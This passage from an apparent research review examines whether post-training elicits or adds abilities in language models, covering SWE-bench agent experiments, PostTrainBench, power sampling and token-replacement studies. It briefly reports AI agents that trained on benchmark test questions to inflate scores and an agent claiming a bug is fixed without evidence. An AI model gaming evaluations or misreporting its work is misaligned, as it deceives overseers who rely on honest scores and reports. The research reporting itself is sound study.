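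The low submission rates understate how often the pretrained-only models solved tasks. Pretrained-only Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2% of tasks but submitted in only 20.6% of runs, so at least 40% of its successes must have come from runs in which it fixed the bug but never submitted. For MiMo-V2.5, the share was at least 29%. The scaffold evidently graded whatever changes were in the files when the run ended, so failing to submit didn't lower the benchmark score. In practical use, though, the agent would have kept working until something stopped it. The pretrained-only runs were limited to 30 steps, and a longer limit might have produced more submissions.

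Empty patches always fail. To see how much they matter, split the success rate into two factors:

success rate = share of runs with a non-empty patch × share of those patches that pass.

| Version | Non-empty patches | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B before | 77.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B after | 87.0% | 56.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5 before | 65.3% | 57.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 after | 98.4% | 75.2% |

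If post-training had only reduced MiMo-V2.5's empty patches, without changing the quality of its other patches, the model would have solved about 57% of tasks, a gain of 19 points out of the 36 percentage points it actually gained. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-35B gives 4 of 15 points. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that the tasks on which a model produced an empty patch were no harder than the rest. Even so, persisting long enough to change the code seems to have been a large part of MiMo-V2.5's improvement and a small part of Qwen3.5-35B's.

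Better patches account for the rest. Post-trained models more often changed exactly the files that the official fix changed, even though the pretrained-only versions were given three borrowed steps, which sometimes opened a relevant file.

### Different scaffolds for the two versions

The main confound is that the scaffold and prompt changed along with the model. Qin and colleagues call their comparison descriptive for this reason. The pretrained-only models had a document-like format, the borrowed steps and up to two hints. The post-trained models started from the task statement and used the chat format they had been trained on.

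Some of these differences favoured the pretrained-only models, which did worse without the borrowed steps. The gap would therefore probably have been larger if all the models had started from the task statement alone.

Scaffolds also affect the scores of post-trained models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4 from 64.9% in a minimal scaffold to 72.7% in its developer's own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores range from 52.8% to 63.7%. A difference of 8 to 11 points would be more than half of Qwen3.5-35B's measured gain but less than a third of MiMo-V2.5's.

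Differences in scaffold may also explain why the reported score of post-trained Qwen3.5-35B, 69.2%, is so much higher than its score in the table. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops Qwen, runs its SWE-bench tests in an internal scaffold with a context of 200,000 tokens. Post-training added 15 points based on the score in the table, or 35 based on the reported score. MiMo-V2.5's gain is too large for such differences in scaffold to explain away.

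### Imprecise edits and endless exploration

Before post-training, the two models failed in different ways. Qin and colleagues compared their failures on 100 tasks, with three runs each under ASAP.

| Outcome in 300 runs | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99 | 126 |
| Empty patch | 73 | 101 |
| Non-empty patch that failed | 128 | 73 |
| Failed patches that broke something that had worked | 44 | 20 |
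| Failed patches that didn't touch the product's code | 19 | 5 |
| Runs that ended because of repetition | 9 | 24 |

Qwen3.5-35B edited readily but imprecisely. Only 44% of its non-empty patches were correct, and its failed patches were larger than MiMo-V2.5's, with a median of 16 changed lines against 11. The researchers read the runs and found that it tended to edit at the wrong level of the program, implement only part of the required behaviour, or change more than it needed to. In the date-parsing example, it might have changed every function that calls the parser instead of the parser itself.

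MiMo-V2.5 got 63% of its non-empty patches right, but a third of its runs produced none. It often kept searching and reading files, sometimes repeating itself, without settling on a change. An agent like this may well be able to fix a bug once it has found it, but it has trouble moving from reading code to changing it.

Post-training seems to have improved MiMo-V2.5's fixes as well as getting it to attempt more of them, unless the change of scaffold made the fixes easier to find. Its higher accuracy before post-training could be partly because it edited only when the fix was fairly clear. If so, accuracy should have fallen when post-training got it to edit in nearly every run, since that added the harder cases, but it rose from 58% to 75% across the full benchmark.

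The two profiles need different training. Qin and colleagues suggest teaching Qwen3.5-35B to prefer small, correct patches over broad ones, and training MiMo-V2.5 on trajectories that go from limited exploration to a definite hypothesis, an edit and a test. A general instruction to persist might help MiMo-V2.5 a little, but it would help Qwen3.5-35B less, because that model's problem is editing the wrong thing.

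### Eight untuned tries against one post-trained try

Given four tries at each task, pretrained-only Qwen3.5-35B solved 50.2% of tasks at least once, about the same as the 49.4% that its post-trained version solved in a single try. With eight tries, the pretrained-only model solved 56.2%. Pretrained-only MiMo-V2.5 solved only 59.4% in eight tries, well below the 74.0% that its post-trained version solved in one.

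Post-training seems to have mostly made Qwen3.5-35B reliable at things it could already do, while it also gave MiMo-V2.5 new abilities. There is some evidence for the new abilities in MiMo-V2.5. Its post-trained version solved 370 of the 500 tasks in an average run, while the pretrained-only version solved 297 at least once in eight attempts. The post-trained version therefore solved at least 73 tasks per average run that the pretrained-only version had failed on all eight attempts.

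Eight failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability, though. If it has a 5% chance of solving a task on each try, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. More tries would have produced more successes, but with diminishing returns. Pretrained-only MiMo-V2.5's score rose by 8.8 points from one try to two, 7.3 from two to four, and 5.6 from four to eight. Even if every further doubling added 5.6 points, the model would need about 49 tries to reach 74%.

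The evidence on Qwen3.5-35B is weaker still, because the totals don't show which tasks each version solved. The pretrained-only model solved 281 tasks at least once in eight tries, and the post-trained model solved 247 in an average run. All 247 could be among the 281, or dozens could be tasks the pretrained-only model never solved. The comparison also depends on the scaffold. The post-trained model's reported score is 69.2%, which is 13 points higher than the pretrained-only model's result over eight tries. By that measure, Qwen3.5-35B looks much more like MiMo-V2.5.

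A better test would compare the versions on each task, using the same scaffold and many more tries. It would also check the intermediate steps, since a model can have most of the abilities a task requires and still almost never finish it.

### A small dose of fine-tuning

Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the pretrained-only models on the same 70,000 examples, to see whether the models kept their ranking after learning to follow instructions, not to get the best possible scores. They then ran each fine-tuned model three times on all 500 tasks with SWE-agent.

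| Model | Pass@1 before, under ASAP | Pass@1 after fine-tuning | Gain | Pass@8 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.6 points | 23.00% | 31.60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.2 points | 24.20% | 31.80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.8 points | 46.60% | 37.60% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.2 points | 56.20% | 53.20% |

Fine-tuning left the ranking unchanged, but the gains were uneven. The two weakest models improved by about 12 points and solved more tasks in three tries than they had in eight before fine-tuning. The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about 3 points. They may have already learned during pretraining much of what the fine-tuning examples taught, which would fit their strong results without post-training.

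The small gains may understate the effect of fine-tuning, because ASAP had given the untuned models a head start with borrowed steps. If the fine-tuned models began from the task statement alone, as agents in SWE-agent normally do, they had to make up for the loss of those steps before their scores could rise. A fairer baseline for Qwen3.5-35B's 37% after fine-tuning would then be the 24% it scored without borrowed steps on the 100-task sample, and the gain would be closer to 13 points than 3.

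Comparing the lightly fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B with the official post-trained release avoids this difficulty, since both ran with SWE-agent outside ASAP. The official release scored 49.4%, 12 points higher than the lightly fine-tuned model. The full post-training therefore improved this model more than fine-tuning on 70,000 examples did. The extra gain may have come from more demonstrations, better ones or reinforcement learning.

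Xiaomi's results for its next generation of models suggest that reinforcement learning can account for a gain of that size. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports scores during training on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which had already gone through agent-centred mid-training and a short SFT stage, rose from 48.7% to 65.7% during reinforcement learning that cost $0.9 million. The larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% at a cost of $2.6 million. Both models were already capable agents before reinforcement learning, so these gains are weak evidence of what it would do for a model fresh from pretraining.

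### How cheaply a model can learn to call functions

Post-training can teach a model some things very cheaply. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents post-train four pretrained-only models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. An agent had ten hours on one GPU, costing up to about $30, to improve one model on one benchmark. It could use any method except training on the test questions or swapping in another model.

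The benchmark closest to agentic work was a part of BFCL, a test of function calling. Each item gives the model a request and a function description, and the model must write one call with exactly the right arguments. The four pretrained-only models averaged 1.5%. Worked examples in a plain-text prompt raised their average to only 1.7%, although the same kind of help more than doubled their scores on school mathematics and short programs. The developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 85%.

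GPT-5.1 Codex Max, working as the agent, trained Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-tuned version. With newer agents, the four models averaged 94.4% when GPT-5.6 Sol trained them but only 47.1% when Claude Opus 4.8 did, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

Ten hours of training on one GPU is unlikely to have taught a small model much about the world or about programming. Rank and colleagues think that pretrained-only models often fail such tests because they answer in the wrong format, even when they have the knowledge. The function-calling result fits this view. The models could barely use worked examples of function calls, yet a little training was enough, which also shows that prompting can fail even when a model has the knowledge it needs.

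Cheating may have inflated some of the agents' results. The public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data, and several agents trained on them. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases and replaced the score of each run it flagged with the untuned model's score, but the model could have missed some. The official models' 85% score is independent evidence that post-training teaches function calling well.

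Abilities that require more than learning a format were much harder to add. Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's models had a weighted average of 36.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions and 7.5% before training. On competition mathematics, they scored 7.5%, compared with 29.2% for the official versions. Completing a task also requires much more than writing one correct call.

### Instruction-tuned models without agent training

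Many ordinary instruction-tuned models are not decent agents, which suggests that pretrained-only models lack more than the ability to follow instructions and write valid calls. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, tested three post-trained models on SWE-bench Verified before and after fine-tuning them on records of agents fixing bugs.

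| Post-trained model | No added agent training | After agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 4.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 31.8% |

The two Qwen2.5 models are instruction-tuned coding models, but they solved almost nothing until they were trained on agent trajectories. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports a similar gain for a larger model. Qwen3-32B scored 23.2% as released and 52.6% after fine-tuning on agent trajectories, both in the OpenHands scaffold.

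Wang and colleagues label the first column "no agentic training", which isn't quite right for Qwen3-8B. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the last stage of Qwen3's own post-training was partly meant to strengthen agent abilities. The label is accurate only in that Wang and colleagues hadn't yet added any agentic training of their own. Qwen3-8B's low score therefore suggests that a modest amount of general agent training may not be enough for this kind of work either.

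Pretrained-only Qwen3.5-9B scored 22% to 33% under ASAP, better than all three models in the first column. The comparison is loose because Qwen3.5-9B is newer and had the borrowed steps. Still, the result suggests that instruction tuning is a poor guide to whether a model can work as an agent. Exposure to agentic work, at any stage of training, may matter more.

Agent training also made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at some tasks. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing short programs, fell from 37.2% to 24.1%, and its score on BFCL, a test of function calling, fell from 23.2% to 15.8%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs, rose more than sixfold, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal tasks, rose only from 0% to 2.4%.

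Models fine-tuned on trajectories may partly be learning the particular interface. To test this, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions available to an agent and kept everything else the same, including the description of what each action does. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, fine-tuning on trajectories raised Gemma3-12B's score from 22.5% to 46% with the original action names. The fine-tuned model scored 31.5% with synonyms, compared with 25% before fine-tuning, and 13% with meaningless symbols, compared with 27% before fine-tuning.

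The trained agents sometimes kept trying to use the old names, although the prompt listed the new ones. Training had caused this failure to follow instructions. The damage varied between environments. In many of them, trained models still outperformed untrained ones after the names changed, so they had also learned something about the tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on simpler trajectories, each focused on one tool, might help models learn more about what the tools do and less about their surface form. None of the SWE-bench comparisons above renamed the tools, so some of the gains from agent training could come from familiarity with one scaffold's commands.

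## Recovering trained reasoning from an untuned model on maths problems

The best evidence for the view that post-training only elicits existing abilities comes from mathematics, where a model writes one solution, a program checks the final answer, and nothing outside the text changes. On such problems, researchers have recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning without changing the pretrained-only model's weights. Some methods use only that model, while others also use some of the trained model's decisions, and the two kinds support quite different conclusions.

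### From chat style to repeated sampling

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for elicitation in chat. It replaced chat tuning with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chatbot. GPT models graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the responses to 1,000 requests for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. Pretrained-only Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its official chat version. With URIAL, Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

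The same team compared the pretrained-only and chat versions of Llama-2-7B token by token. Both models ranked the same next token first at 77.7% of positions in the chat model's responses. Most of the large differences were in stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank". But URIAL's responses were weak on mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues warned that models might still need tuning for these subjects and for use as interactive agents.

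In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on maths problems before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a pretrained-only model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, could widen that range.

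Only their maths results apply directly to pretrained-only models, because their coding and visual experiments started from models that already had some tuning. Since a model can reach a correct final answer by luck, the team read the pretrained-only model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The check was less conclusive for AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, because only a handful of problems qualified. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem would include the correct answer about 23% of the time.

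Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found something similar for instruction tuning. With 20 attempts at each school-level problem, pretrained-only Kimi-K2 solved 97.9% and its tuned version solved 95.8%. However, they started the pretrained-only model's attempts from different first tokens and sampled the tuned model in the ordinary way, which may have made the pretrained-only model's attempts more varied.

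### Power sampling

Someone who wants one good answer can't use pass@k without a way to pick out the correct attempt. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a pretrained-only model to produce its better solutions on the first try. If reinforcement learning mostly makes probable solutions more probable, they reasoned, a sampling method should be able to do the same. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a whole text x with probability proportional to

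p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the text and α is greater than 1. They used α = 4. If one solution is twice as probable as another under the model, power sampling should then produce it 16 times as often.

Low-temperature sampling looks similar but raises the probability of each next token to the power α separately. It therefore ignores how the choice of one token affects the probability of what follows. Suppose a model can start a solution with algebra or with a guess. Algebra has a probability of 40% and leads to just one solution. The guess has a probability of 60% but leads to three different solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, the weights for the first step are:

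| Method | Weight of algebra | Weight of the guess | Chance of algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Low temperature | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power sampling | 0.40² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 | 57% |

Power sampling makes the most probable complete solution more likely, while low temperature makes it less likely. With α = 4, the model would choose algebra 16% of the time at low temperature and 84% of the time under power sampling. Power sampling might help with reasoning because an early mistake can have a high probability when many weak solutions follow from it.

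Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximated it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The sampler extends the solution by a block of 192 tokens, using the model at low temperature.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the solution so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
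3. It compares the old text x with the new text x′ and accepts the new one with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}. Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and this term corrects for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.
4. After ten such attempts at revision, it adds the next block.

The procedure never checks whether the mathematics is right. For a typical solution of 679 tokens, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation and takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

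Karan and Du tested two pretrained-only models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems first used to evaluate Codex.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
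| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning for both models. It beat reinforcement learning on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but the reinforcement learning had used only maths problems. Lowering the sampling temperature, which needs no extra compute, produced 77% of power sampling's improvement on MATH-500 for the first model and 63% for the second. Karan and Du's largest gain, from 21.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini, which was already instruction-tuned.

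It is also doubtful that the power distribution itself explains the gains. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that, with a realistic amount of compute, the samplers don't come close to sampling from that distribution. They behave more like a search that keeps the most probable text it has found. A much simpler method, which periodically kept the most probable partial solutions and dropped the rest, largely reproduced the gains of a later power sampler. When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely, accuracy exceeded that of low-temperature sampling only if the model already suited the task.

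A higher chance of a correct solution also does not always lead to a better final choice. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that power sampling can raise the total probability of correct solutions but raise the probability of the most popular wrong answer even more. A majority vote over several samples may then be less accurate than without power sampling.

### A test on harder problems

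In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of recovering the gain on one pair of models. They trained pretrained-only Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations, and removed from the training data problems that duplicated the older AIME exams. They tested both versions on MATH-500 and on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

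Power sampling raised the pretrained-only model's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, closing little of the gap to the trained model's 84.4%. The improvement is smaller than Karan and Du's, perhaps partly because ordinary sampling in this test already used a fairly low temperature. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It raised the score on the 2025 problems from 9.6% to 13.8%, but taking the most probable token at every step gave 13.3%. On the earlier problems, it matched ordinary sampling at 10.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did slightly worse with power sampling than without it.

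Long solutions seem to be part of the problem. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so a method that favours probable text may produce it.

The other methods changed particular tokens. In the most successful one, both models processed the same text at every step. If they ranked the same next token first, the pretrained-only model sampled a token as usual. Otherwise, the program inserted the RL-trained model's top-ranked token. The table gives the results on the 120 AIME problems.

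| What the pretrained-only model was given | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright, I" as its opening | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then its own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| The RL-trained model's first choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% | 43.33% |
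| *RL-trained model on its own* | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is rough, since adding "I" to the opening halved it, and the untuned model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Still, most of the gain clearly came from later choices. The RL-trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the untuned model to write it by rule did considerable harm. Pausing helps when there is something to check, which a fixed rule can't identify.

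With many attempts, this pair followed the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. The RL-trained model scored 19.8% on one attempt and the pretrained-only model scored 10.3%, but after 256 attempts both scored about 61% to 62%. The pretrained-only model with borrowed tokens reached 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were useful on more problems than it solved on its own.

### Openings that come from the training data

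In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised models' maths scores by fixing how their answers began. When they forced pretrained-only Olmo-3-7B to begin with a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. The opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning also made these openings much more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65%.

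They chose each opening without using the correct answers, by looking for one after which repeated attempts agreed on an answer. They also let the models write almost four times as many tokens as Zhang and colleagues did. This higher limit, the different models and the mostly easier problems may partly explain why the openings recovered more of the gain.

An opening word could improve a model's reasoning because it suggests careful thought, or because careful reasoning followed it in the training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test the two explanations, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When responses opened with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited sample scored 2.4%.

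Mid-training had therefore taught the model to associate an opening with reasoning. It isn't the only source of the effect, because "Okay" had improved accuracy before mid-training and still worked after the word had been removed from the sample. But Olmo had already been trained on many examples of the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning later rewarded. Bringing out this reasoning with a single word supports the view that the last stage of training elicits abilities the model already has. It doesn't show that a model trained only on ordinary web text could reason in the same way.

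### How many tokens the trained model has to supply

Three earlier studies had also replaced tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues paired pretrained-only Qwen2.5-32B with each of two versions of it trained with different reinforcement learning recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. They replaced one model's token with the other's wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount.

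| RL-trained version and problems | Tokens borrowed | Before | With borrowed tokens | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B of Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2022–2025 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 18.4% | 19.3% |

The model that had gained more from training had to supply more tokens, about 280 per solution for DAPO and 38 for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, putting about 29 of the untuned model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's solutions. The SimpleRL model's score fell from 25.5% to the untuned model's level, although most of the inserted tokens looked reasonable in context.

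In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (May 2026), Akgül, Kannan and colleagues reported that replacing 1% to 4% of the untuned model's tokens reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Their method guaranteed this match. Both models always chose their most likely token, and the program used the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed, so the combined text was identical to what the trained model would have written alone. The study by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because the untuned model still sampled at random wherever the two models agreed.

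In Akgül and colleagues' more informative control, replacing tokens at the same positions with random alternatives did no better than leaving the untuned model alone. The other replacement study from May, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that correcting about 4% of tokens at points of strong disagreement beat replacing 25% at random or at the start. In its Llama pair, where the stronger model had learned from another model's solutions, recovering 91% of the gap in pass@8 required correcting about 20% of tokens. Meng and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning changed a model's predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

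### Borrowing only the timing

A borrowed token can contain part of the solution. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to borrow only the decision to use a certain kind of reasoning and let the untuned model write every word.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, based on the model's internal activity while it wrote them. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the untuned model toward that behaviour when added to its internal activity. Both models read the same text during a solution. Where they disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add, and the untuned model then chose the token.

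Steering four pretrained-only Qwen2.5 models on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered, on average, about 76% of the gap between them and their RL-trained versions. For four models trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation), the same method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

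The controls suggest that both the timing of the steering and the kind of step chosen matter. In two of the RL-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and steering with random vectors made the models worse than no steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and none for the smaller one.

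The 76% average overstates how well the method works on harder problems, because it includes simple school problems and very small models with little to gain. On MATH-500, the method raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 81.8%, but the trained version scored 95.8%, so 40% of the gap remained. The researchers had also optimised the vectors to reproduce the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors didn't come purely from the untuned model. The team acknowledges that the low figure for distilled models could mean that its method failed to find suitable vectors.

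### Few changed tokens can contain a lot of learning

Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a lot even if only 4% of tokens account for the gain. The trained model chooses each of those tokens based on all the text so far, and everything afterwards builds on that choice. Similarly, a club player might start beating much stronger opponents if a grandmaster took over one move in 25, always at the critical moment. The club player would have thought of most of the grandmaster's moves, but knowing which one to play is a large part of a grandmaster's skill.

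There were also enough borrowed tokens that the trained model could have done the hard part of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the untuned model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found about 250 borrowed tokens in each. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough to specify an AIME answer. Nothing suggests that the borrowed tokens dictated the answers, and three quarters of them only changed ordinary wording. But the small percentage of borrowed tokens doesn't show that the untuned model did most of the reasoning. Borrowing also nearly doubled the length of the untuned model's responses, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, so it affected much more of the text than the borrowed tokens themselves.

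Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's choice was among the untuned model's top three candidates more than 80% of the time, even where the models disagreed strongly. This proves little, because a model that ranks the right step second at a hundred important points still needs some way to choose it. Zhang and colleagues could use the untuned model's uncertainty alone to predict where the two models would differ. But when they made the untuned model commit to its own first choice where the models disagreed, it got less than a third of the extra benefit that the trained model's choices brought.

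A fixed opening is better evidence for elicitation because it is the same for every problem, so it can't carry information about the solution. Any improvement it produces must come from what the untuned model already learned, including in mid-training. By this stricter measure, elicitation explains about a third of the gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME and all of it for Olmo on MATH-500.

The remaining skill may still be cheap to learn. Akgül and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 of its own solutions to 50 problems that it solved only some of the time. At points where the model was uncertain, the training made the choices from correct solutions more likely and those from wrong solutions less likely. This cost about $5 and raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, at an estimated cost of $600 and $6,300, scored 65.6% and 73.2%. For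 a smaller model, learning only from correct solutions gave about half the improvement of learning from both kinds. This fits the view that pretrained-only models are unreliable on such problems and that a modest amount of practice with feedback can make them more reliable.

### Why agents may be different

All of these methods depend on the ability to go back or try again. Power sampling rewrites a solution from an earlier point as if the first version had never existed. An agent can't do this after sending an email or overwriting the only copy of a file. In a coding benchmark, the scaffold could restore a saved copy of the environment, but it would then have to redo every later action because the old observations would no longer be valid. By Karan and Du's compute formula, ten revisions after each step of a 30-step run would take about 75 times as many actions as an ordinary run.

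Even with perfect resets, probable text might be a poor guide to what an agent should do next. A maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it, while an agent has to find out what is in a file or whether a test passes. After an edit, power sampling could favour claiming without evidence that the bug is fixed over running another test, as in auto-suggestive delusion.

A good opening may carry over better to agentic work, because a scaffold can force one after every observation, and changing the format of the run helped pretrained-only models with software tasks. But an agent's later decisions depend on results that aren't known when a fixed opening is chosen, and on AIME, later decisions already accounted for most of the gain. Agents also usually learn first from demonstrations, and steering recovered much less of the gain from that kind of training.

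The same caution applies to the pass@k results, because Yue and colleagues studied single answers. They suggested that multi-turn interaction with an environment is one way reinforcement learning could teach a model something new. Pass@k comparisons with tools can test this idea.

NVIDIA's replay of successful bug fixes is the closest agent experiment to token replacement. In it, pretrained-only DeepSeek-V4-Pro could often write the decisive edit when given several attempts. But a strong agent had chosen all the earlier actions, so the model had much more help than the untuned models in the maths experiments, which had only a few tokens replaced. A closer test would let the pretrained-only agent work in an environment that researchers can reset, and replace its action only where a trained agent would do something different. Random replacements at the same steps would be the control.

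## Adding agent trajectories before post-training

A pretrained-only model might be a poor agent because next-token prediction is the wrong training objective for the job, or because ordinary text contains too few examples of an agent at work. Mid-training on agent trajectories can help separate these explanations, because it changes the text but keeps the objective. If the resulting model works well as an agent before any post-training, the objective can't be the main obstacle.

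### One model across five stages of pretraining

Qin and colleagues tested nine versions of their own 30-billion-parameter model, saved over the course of pretraining, on SWE-bench Verified. They used ASAP, their method of having an untuned model continue an agent's run. The first stage of pretraining used general text, and the table shows the later stages.

| Stage | Main change in the data | Length of training texts | Tasks resolved at the end |
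|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Questions and answers, instruction-following examples | 8,000 tokens | 10.15% |
| 3 | First agent trajectories | 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | More trajectories | 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | More trajectories | 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

Stage 2 mostly taught the model the format. The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. If invalid calls occurred independently, the share of 20-call runs with no invalid calls would have risen from about 1% to 55%. Yet after Stage 2, only 36.33% of runs produced a patch that the scaffold could apply, and 10.15% resolved the task. Most of the remaining failures must have had a cause other than invalid calls.

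In stage 3, the model's behaviour changed. It tested its work in 65.64% of runs, produced a usable patch in 63.88%, and got stuck in loops less often. It also edited the source code on its own initiative more often, in 42.86% of runs. (This measure must leave out some edits, since more runs than that ended with a patch.) Of the usable patches, 43% resolved the task, up from 28%. If the model had only written more patches of the same quality as before, it would have resolved about 18% of tasks, so the larger number of patches explains nearly 8 of the 17 points gained.

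The improvement was fairly specific to agentic work. In the last third of stage 3, the share of tasks resolved rose by 4.35 points, while the model's average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09.

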